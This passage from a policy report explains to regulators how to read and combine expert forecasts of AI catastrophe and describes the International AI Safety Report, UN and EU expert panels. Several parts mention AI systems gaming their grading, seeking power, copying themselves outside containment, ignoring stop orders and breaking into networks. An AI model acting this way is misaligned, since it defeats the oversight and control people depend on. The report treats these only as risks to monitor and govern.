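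The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. It is easy to misread this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Since the date assumes that AGI arrives this century, the chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance that it would matter even more, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans. But the update has no new forecast of extinction or catastrophe, so regulators can't use it to learn how the 3% and 0.38% have changed since 2022. Greater impact doesn't necessarily mean proportionally greater danger. Most experts and superforecasters in the panel expected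 AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

Individual researchers disagreed sharply later in the year. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

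Another researcher, Ege Erdil, expects a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

These two views are hard to compare because Christiano was talking about a takeover and Erdil about what AI would be able to do. If a takeover requires AI of the kind Erdil described, someone who accepts Erdil's 20% can't put the chance of a takeover before 2029 above 20%. If they also thought people would keep control of such AI half the time, they would put it at 10%. Some people would call a 10% chance of losing control of the world high, so Christiano and Erdil might disagree more about the dates than about the danger. An official could find out by asking both for the probability of the same event by the same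 year.

### Combining forecasts

Suppose a regulator does this with four experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 10 + 30) ÷ 4 ≈ 10.3%.

The median is halfway between the two middle answers, or 5.5%. A third method uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The four odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.1111 and 0.4286. Multiplying them and taking the fourth root gives their geometric mean, about 0.0263. Turned back into a probability, this is

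0.0263 ÷ 1.0263 ≈ 2.6%.

So the regulator can report 10.3% (the mean), 5.5% (the median) or 2.6% (the geometric mean of odds) from the same four answers. The methods also respond differently to extreme views. If the least worried expert lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean of odds falls to about 0.8%, while the mean hardly changes and the median doesn't change. If the most worried expert goes from 30% to 60%, the mean rises to 17.8% and the geometric mean of odds to 3.5%, and the median again doesn't change.

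The mean makes sense if the regulator thinks each expert is equally likely to be right and wants to calculate an average loss. The geometric method suits experts who each have a different piece of the evidence, because it gives a tenfold difference between small odds the same weight as one between large odds. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer. In the 2022 tournament, the median was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but only on questions with short deadlines.

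Because the estimate depends so much on the method, the regulator should choose the method before seeing the experts' answers and publish all four answers. A minister who sees only "5.5%" won't know that no expert gave an answer close to it.

### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

Instead of asking for one overall probability, analysts can ask for the probability of each step and multiply. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for loss of control. Carlsmith gave 65% to advanced planning systems becoming possible and affordable, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. The next step, in which some of these systems seek power and cause more than about $1 trillion in damage, got 65%. Together these give

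0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

Two further steps, ending in the permanent loss of human power, reduced Carlsmith's original total to about 5%.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose one in ten criminal groups can break into a network, and one in ten of all groups could take it over if they were already inside. Multiplying these figures gives 1%. But if 80% of the groups that can break in can also take over the network, the right answer is 8%. Analysts who ignore such connections can easily underestimate a risk.

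A long chain of steps can also mislead because people avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who gives 80% to each of ten steps ends up with 11%, even if they would have given 50% to the whole scenario. The chain also leaves out unforeseen routes to the same disaster.

Errors multiply too. Suppose an analyst gives each of five steps a 10% chance, but each figure could be three times too high or too low. The central estimate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five errors go the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of

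3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

The true chance could then be as high as about one in 400 or as low as one in 24 million. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the likely error shrinks to a factor of about 12. But the estimator's optimism or pessimism often affects every step, so the errors are probably not independent.

### A model built on hacking tests

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. In each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They calculated the chance of success from a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

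To see how this works, take some invented figures. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million, the expected loss is $100 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes

1,500 × 0.03 × $5 million = $225 million.

AI has added $125 million a year, although neither factor has even doubled.

Murray and colleagues took their baseline from records of attacks before criminals made much use of AI. To estimate AI's effect, they showed cybersecurity experts a task from one of two hacking benchmarks and asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve it. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the range each expert gave and multiplied them to produce a range for the total loss.

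This takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 experts, nine agreed, and those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five imaginary experts. When they also used the model for the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were close to the human experts', but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

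In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers think it fell partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average. An official who saw only the results could have concluded that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

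Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The figures describe yearly economic damage, not the probability of a global catastrophe. The study also predates Mythos, so its considerably higher damage estimates for an imaginary AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks may now be more relevant. The study is most useful for helping experts find exactly which number they disagree about.

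*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used a similar calculation to compare companies' danger thresholds. Its evidence of hacking ability came from tests on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps. It also adjusted the expected harm for how a company releases the model, since criminals can change an open-weight model more freely than one they rent.

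Even the starting point of Anterola and colleagues' hacking model is very uncertain. They put the world's yearly damage from cybercrime without AI at about $500 billion, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. They call the model's other values illustrative because they chose them themselves. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set a numerical threshold. Since they could not calculate even that much more modest figure, a regulator has little reason to trust a precise probability of a man-made pandemic.

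Nobody has yet found a good way to check such models against reality. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, lists validation among its open questions.

### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound basis for their figures. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has ever happened. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory for AI. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that counting deaths from today's AI would reveal little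 about the future systems that worry people.

That leaves personal judgements, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. They point out that the estimates of the 75th-percentile AI specialist and the 25th-percentile superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100. Track records can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an evaluator using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to tell confidently which of two forecasters was better, if one always gave the true probability of an event and the other did the same except that they never gave an answer below 1%. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone being able to prove it.

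Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to join a forecasting tournament about it. Inflated estimates matter because even a small probability can seem to justify almost any policy. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to the public with more than a guess.

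The usual reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities, because their decisions imply one. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost €100 billion. It is worth the money if the yearly chance of the disaster is above

€10 million ÷ (0.5 × €100 billion) = 0.02%,

or one in 5,000. An official who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Writing the figure down at least lets others challenge it.

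This reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The official may also have rejected the safeguard because it probably wouldn't work or because the law didn't allow it, in which case the decision implies nothing about the chance of disaster. The calculation does give experts an easier question to answer, because those who can't agree whether the chance is 0.1% or 10% can still agree that it is above 0.02%. A later section covers how to set such thresholds.

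Narayanan and Kapoor would accept policies that help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high. The objection is strong, because Narayanan and Kapoor's convincing case against relying on particular percentages doesn't justify assuming that the true risk is small.

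### What a regulator can take from the numbers

A regulator can safely say that informed people disagree widely about the chance of extinction from AI, and that the median forecast of each group in the largest tournament was above zero. This is enough to justify seeking better evidence and paying for inexpensive precautions. But a regulator could not safely tell a court that the risk is 3%, or a minister that superforecasters have shown it to be below 1%.

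Comparisons within one model are usually more reliable than its totals. Suppose a model predicts that a safeguard would cut expected damage from $200 million to $100 million. If the analysts have overestimated the damage per attack tenfold, the true figures are $20 million and $10 million, and the safeguard still halves the damage. The comparison fails if they misjudged how well the safeguard works, so the regulator should test that assumption first.

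Officials can also use the steps in a chain to decide what to monitor. For loss of control, they could ask companies to report any agent that copies itself to an outside computer or keeps running after an order to stop. They could also ask forecasters in advance how much such an event would change their estimates. If a worried forecaster and a sceptical one both expect a large change, evidence about such events is worth collecting.

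Milestone forecasts can show when a plan needs updating. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview version of Mythos. AI was therefore already close to the December forecast in May, and a regulator who had planned around December would have had good reason to start work sooner.

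## Expert panels that review the evidence

Few regulators have time to read every forecast, laboratory trial and payroll study and work out why the findings differ, so governments have set up panels of scientists to do this for them. Earlier sections have drawn heavily on two of these panels, the team that writes the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The EU has its own scientific panel, whose members can also send formal warnings to the office that enforces the AI Act.

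### Three panels

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil-society organisations and an advisory panel then comment on the full text. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 countries each nominated one member of the panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. Panel members give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it.

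The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out subjects that the first edition covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It would therefore be more useful to the national security adviser described in this report's first section than to the consumer regulator.

The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025. The 40 members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They cover a broader range of topics than Bengio's team does, including health, education, culture and children's rights. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

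The European Commission appointed the EU panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The experts mainly advise the AI Office on testing and classifying general-purpose models, but national authorities can also ask for their help. If the consumer regulator's country were in the EU, its staff could request an expert for an investigation under the AI Act, and the AI Office would decide within two weeks whether to provide one.

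| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution | EU AI Act |
| Selection | Chair and writing team, with advisers whom governments nominate; over 100 experts in all | 40 people whom the General Assembly appointed | 60 people whom the Commission chose after an open call |
| Method | Review of existing research, with several rounds of comments | Review of existing research | Advice on request, plus warnings on the panel's own initiative |
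| Dissent | Writers decide which comments to accept | "Broad consensus"; members needn't endorse every point | Majority vote for a formal warning |
| Output | Full report, with shorter updates between editions | Yearly report and thematic briefs | Opinions, questions for companies, warnings |
| Power | None; makes no policy recommendations | None; aims not to prescribe policy | Can make the AI Office consider a risk and can ask it to obtain company information |

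The panels share several members. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Fredrik Heintz, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, is on the EU panel, and Bernhard Schölkopf, another senior adviser, is on the UN panel. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an informal reviewer of the report's 2026 edition. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but it makes agreement among the panels weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups that had read different studies.

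### From a study to a summary sentence

Panels are useful because they condense the evidence, but this always loses some information. The United Nations panel's summary cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete "has been doubling every four to seven months".

The evaluation organisation METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that this length rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to over two hours in August.

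Epoch AI then fitted trend lines to METR's results. The length of tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it had doubled every 4.6 months. The UN panel reproduced both figures in a chart. The caption explains that the lengths are based on human working time but doesn't mention that they are for a 50% success rate. The summary gives the two figures as "four to seven months".

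A reader of the summary would probably take this as a single rate that nobody has measured precisely. In fact it combines an older rate with a newer, faster one, so the sentence has lost the news that progress sped up. From that range, the first section calculated that tasks would become 11 to 64 times as long while a law took two years to pass. If the newer rate continues, the factor is

2^(24 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 37.

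The older rate would give about 12. An official who knew both trend lines could plan for 37 and expect 12 if progress slowed to its earlier pace.

The missing success rate matters just as much. If a job consists of five tasks in a row and an agent has an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each, it will finish the job about 3% of the time, compared with about 33% if the chance is 80%.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks of about half an hour. A minister who remembered the two-hour figure from the year before might conclude that AI had got worse. "Reliably" probably refers to a stricter standard, such as 80% success, but a reader could not tell that from the sentence.

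Reviews can differ even on the starting point for measuring progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at about 10% at the beginning of 2025, while the UN panel gives 19% for January 2025. The two groups may have used different versions of the test or different cut-off dates. Combining their figures in one graph would give the wrong rate of progress.

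Summaries can also include claims that the studies didn't establish. The UN panel took the difference between American and Danish employment figures as evidence that institutions matter, but much of that difference came from how the researchers measured the effect, as the section on jobs explained.

It was reasonable to shorten each finding for busy readers, and doing so doesn't make the panels untrustworthy. But before putting a number into a law or budget, an official should trace it to the study and write down the success rate, the date and the group of people or tasks it describes.

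### What a consensus can hide

The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". All four imaginary experts in the previous section could agree with that sentence, even though their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 0.1% to 30%, because it doesn't say how likely a catastrophe is.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its preliminary report carries a general disclaimer that members broadly agree with the findings and needn't endorse every point. Readers can't tell how many members had doubts about a particular sentence, or why.

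The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem, although its contributors hold quite different views. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the 2026 edition's writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, have argued that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction. Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of people who all fear the same thing. But readers can't tell which passages the two accepted and which they failed to change.

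One reader may take "likely" to mean a 20% probability and another 90%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) partly solves this problem by defining "likely" in its reports as a probability of at least 66%. Some AI assessments also attach numbers to their judgements. For example, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a British judgement, made with 95–100% confidence, that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027.

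Experts' estimates for rare catastrophes are so far apart that a scale of this kind would give a false impression of precision. A panel could instead poll its members privately on a few well-defined questions and publish all the answers, with a short explanation from those at each end of the range. A minister would learn more about expert opinion from 40 answers to one question than from a sentence that all 40 experts could accept.

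### How quickly the findings go out of date

The UN panel published its first report four months after its first meeting, with a chart of test scores that ran into the spring of 2026. According to the panel, the best models could by then answer 88% of the questions on FrontierMath and about 95% of those on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

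By December, AI had moved from questions with known answers to questions that nobody had been able to answer. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them over an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Even an up-to-date version of the panel's chart would not have shown this change, because a FrontierMath score can't go above 100%.

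The panel expected that agents would "soon" complete software tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. That same month, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Progress on unsupervised work was less even. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

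The evidence on control went out of date fastest. The panel's report of 1 July cited laboratory experiments, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in later that month. The panel's concern turned out to be justified, but a regulator relying on the report in August would have thought the evidence came mostly from laboratories.

The International AI Safety Report has also become outdated. In February it reported that AI could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour. By May, METR had measured 3.1 hours at 80% success for a preview of Mythos. If "reliably" meant 80% success, the new figure was about six times the one reported three months earlier.

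Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report, and began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs for the same reason. These briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report, according to Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

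Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel's working groups report twice a year, and more often on urgent subjects. They would publish each report first as a preliminary draft, then in a final version after consulting the wider expert committee. Officials would get the findings early and know that the drafts had received little review and might change.

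Other findings last longer. In December, companies still designed most of their own safety tests, and most countries still couldn't inspect the models they depend on. Officials can safely rely on a panel's report for such findings and for its explanations of how the evidence fits together, but they should go to the testers to learn about models' latest abilities.

### Who accepts the panels' findings

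A fast review doesn't help if governments don't trust its findings. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

Of the UN's 193 member states, 117 (about 61%) voted for the panel, two voted against it, and 74 abstained or didn't vote. Most governments were willing to have the panel, but their votes didn't commit them to act on its findings.

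The American objection matters more than a single vote normally would because most leading AI companies are American. Without US government support, a panel has little chance of getting information that those companies don't want to publish. The International AI Safety Report is in a similar position because the United States, unlike China, is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition. However, American companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Two Americans also sit on the UN panel in a personal capacity.

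Some of the UN panel's critics worry more about companies than about governments. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. They may well be excellent scientists, and people inside companies know things that outsiders don't. But a panel that was supposed to be free of industry influence will find it awkward to assess their employers. The EU's stricter rule bars its experts from being employees of an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence.

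The obvious comparison is with the IPCC, the climate science panel. Governments help choose the questions it studies, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, but scientists are responsible for assessing the evidence. IPBES, the biodiversity panel, works in much the same way. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it the following year. However, the process is slow, with the IPCC's cycle taking six to seven years and IPBES's about three. Oweke adds that governments have found it harder to agree on the IPCC's reports as climate change has become more politicised.

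AI is changing too fast for reports that come six years apart. If METR's recent trend continued for that long, which is very unlikely, agents would be able to complete tasks about 50,000 times as long by the time the next report came out.

The UN gave its AI panel a yearly schedule, and governments have no right to approve the text of its reports. During negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that didn't set out how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

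The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested, as a compromise, that a separate advisory council could review the yearly report and add footnotes. A government that disagreed could say so in public without delaying the report or changing the scientists' words. That seems better than giving governments line-by-line approval or no role at all, particularly for countries whose local evidence the scientists have overlooked.

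### The EU panel's warnings

The UN panel can publish findings but cannot require governments to read them. The EU panel can oblige the AI Office to consider a risk by issuing a "qualified alert". Some of its members can propose one if they learn, for example, that a new model can break into hospital networks even though it was trained with too little computing power to reach the AI Act's threshold.

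Under the legal text on the European Commission's page *Article 90*, the panel needs only "reason to suspect", not proof, that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. This low standard is one way to address the evidence dilemma.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the rest of the procedure. A majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for the alert. The members send the AI Office the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company. The office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. After informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, it can request information, evaluate the model or begin corrective measures. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert.

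An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The company would then take on the extra duties described earlier. This route usefully supplements the computing threshold, since a small but dangerous model can stay under it.

The panel depends heavily on the AI Office, which it is supposed to warn. The office provides the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office requests, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid. If they need confidential information from a company, at least a third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

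Even if the office agrees, only the expert in charge of the task and up to two contributors may see what the company sends. The other 57 members would have to vote on an alert without reading some of the most important evidence. This protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to win when there is little public evidence.

The public may never hear about an alert. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and matters of strategic interest to the EU, but it doesn't specifically mention alerts. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* had asked for alerts to be published with the names of models and companies removed.

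### October and November 2026

The panel began its first serious work on 9 October, four months after its appointment, when its members held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, the growing difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Afterwards the members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, including the one about every breach of containment.

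The panel first met in person on 23 November. According to the European Commission, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and where it needed scientific help. Members then began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Commission doesn't mention any qualified alert in its accounts of these meetings. That isn't necessarily a failure, because the AI Office already knew about the break-ins and would have learned little from an alert about them. The panel probably did more good by helping to write the questions.

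A better test will come when members suspect a risk that the AI Office has missed or would prefer not to pursue. In late November, the members were still deciding what their first work in each area should cover.

### Proposals for a body with more power

The EU panel has influence only within the EU's market, but agents that escape from a test can attack computers anywhere. After the summer's incidents, several leaders called for an international body that would do more than review research.

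On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The names listed on it include leaders or ministers from 20 countries, among them Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

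Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once chaired. That board can't force countries to follow its standards. If the new board worked the same way, it could agree on common tests and incident reports while each country enforced its own rules. An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to support the idea. On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

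On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

Some new bodies have much vaguer roles. Le Poidevin reported that the AI for Good Global Commission, announced on the day the UN panel published its report, is co-chaired by Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI products.

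The hardest problem for all these proposals is getting the United States and China to join. Neither country signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. In the UN panel's figures for 2025, institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models, or 88%, so an inspector who couldn't enter either country would have few of these models to inspect. Uuk reports that Washington opposes international regulation because it believes regulation would hold back innovation, and that President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make a deal easier, though von der Leyen expects it to take time.

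The members of a smaller group could still share incident reports, test the models on sale in their countries and agree on what evidence they want from a company before it sells there. American and Chinese companies want to sell to Germany, Canada and Singapore, so the group would have some bargaining power. It would have much less over models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Should the scientists also enforce?

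If a new body both assesses the science and checks compliance, its scientists would have better evidence. Bengio's International AI Safety Report and the UN panel mostly depend on what companies and researchers choose to publish. Inspectors with a right of access could see failed tests, near misses and unreleased models. They would also learn which scientific questions matter in practice. For example, a panel could write a more useful chapter on loss of control after spending a month checking one company's containment measures.

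Having one body both test models and review the results would also save time. Under the Finnish and Norwegian proposal, countries would meet when a model crossed a threshold. If a second body had to review the test result before anyone could call the meeting, the model might already be on sale by then.

The main danger of letting a panel's findings automatically trigger restrictions is that governments and companies would fight over the science. Countries already argue over the wording of climate summaries that don't directly oblige them to do anything. If a finding that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon automatically kept the model off the market, the company and its home government would have strong reason to attack the test, the testers and the choice of panel members. Scientists might then hesitate to report the finding, or soften it enough to avoid triggering the ban.

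Another drawback is secrecy, because inspectors see trade secrets and security flaws and so often can't publish their reasons. A scientific assessment persuades people partly because outsiders can check its sources. If Bengio's team relied on confidential files, critics couldn't check whether its conclusions were well founded.

Experts may also have to judge their own earlier claims. An expert who has publicly warned that a model is dangerous may be reluctant to find it safe in a later inspection. EU rules address part of this problem. Before appointing a panel member to evaluate a model, the Commission must check whether the appointment could affect that person's independence in their other work for the panel. But after an alert leads to action, an expert from the panel and two contributors advise on the measures, and nothing in the regulation bars those who proposed the alert from that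 role.

On balance, the case for separating scientific assessment, inspection and policy decisions is stronger, provided the scientists can get evidence and a response to their findings. The scientists would assess the research in public and have no power over any company. Inspectors would check particular models and share what they safely could with the scientists. Elected governments or regulators would decide what to do, because a ban also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, and scientists have no special authority on that.

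The EU is fairly close to this arrangement and could fix the weakest part without a new treaty. When the AI Office closes an alert without acting, it could publish the panel's warning and its reasons for not acting, with confidential details removed. It could also pay the experts who wrote the alert, even if it had not asked for their opinion.

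## Briefings, training and exercises for officials

An expert panel's warning is of little use if nobody at the regulator has the time or training to act on it. Many regulators have only a few people who can act on such warnings, and some of their posts are vacant. Officials can learn about AI from parliamentary researchers, borrowed experts, courses, companies and campaign groups, but whoever pays for the advice often has an interest in what the officials conclude. In one large experiment, a 45-minute briefing changed what officials did. There is much less evidence that courses or scenario exercises change what officials do.

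### Who is there to brief

Shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández said in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in its safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number at 36. Uuk cites a New York Times figure of about 40 from late September. The counts may differ because of their dates or whom they include, but by any of them, the team is small for overseeing the world's most powerful models.

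The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* mentions plans to add 53, though some of these posts may be among the 38.

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office was struggling to hire. It advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, very lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recruitment took months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there was informal pressure to hire from all 27 member states. The safety unit then had no head, and the office still had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post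 had closed in December 2024.

The AI Office is struggling to hire, but Britain's AI Security Institute has had an easier time. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, roughly 90 of them technical. It can pay more than most of the civil service and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025. Unlike the AI Office, though, the institute can't fine anyone.

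The American testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could soften its findings about the technology industry, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

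Other American agencies that regulators rely on are also short of people. The cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, after cuts the year before, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) describes heavy losses at the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau. These two agencies run the surveys that could show whether AI is affecting jobs, so the losses will probably weaken the evidence for every labour ministry that follows the American data.

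### Smaller states

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models for the whole EU, but national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems. Malta, with about half a million people, therefore needs much of the same expertise as Germany. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act requires governments to give these authorities adequate staff, money and equipment. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, so a government can probably comply with very few.

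EU member states had to designate their authorities under the AI Act and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025, but many were slow to do even this. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that seven months after the deadline, the European Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

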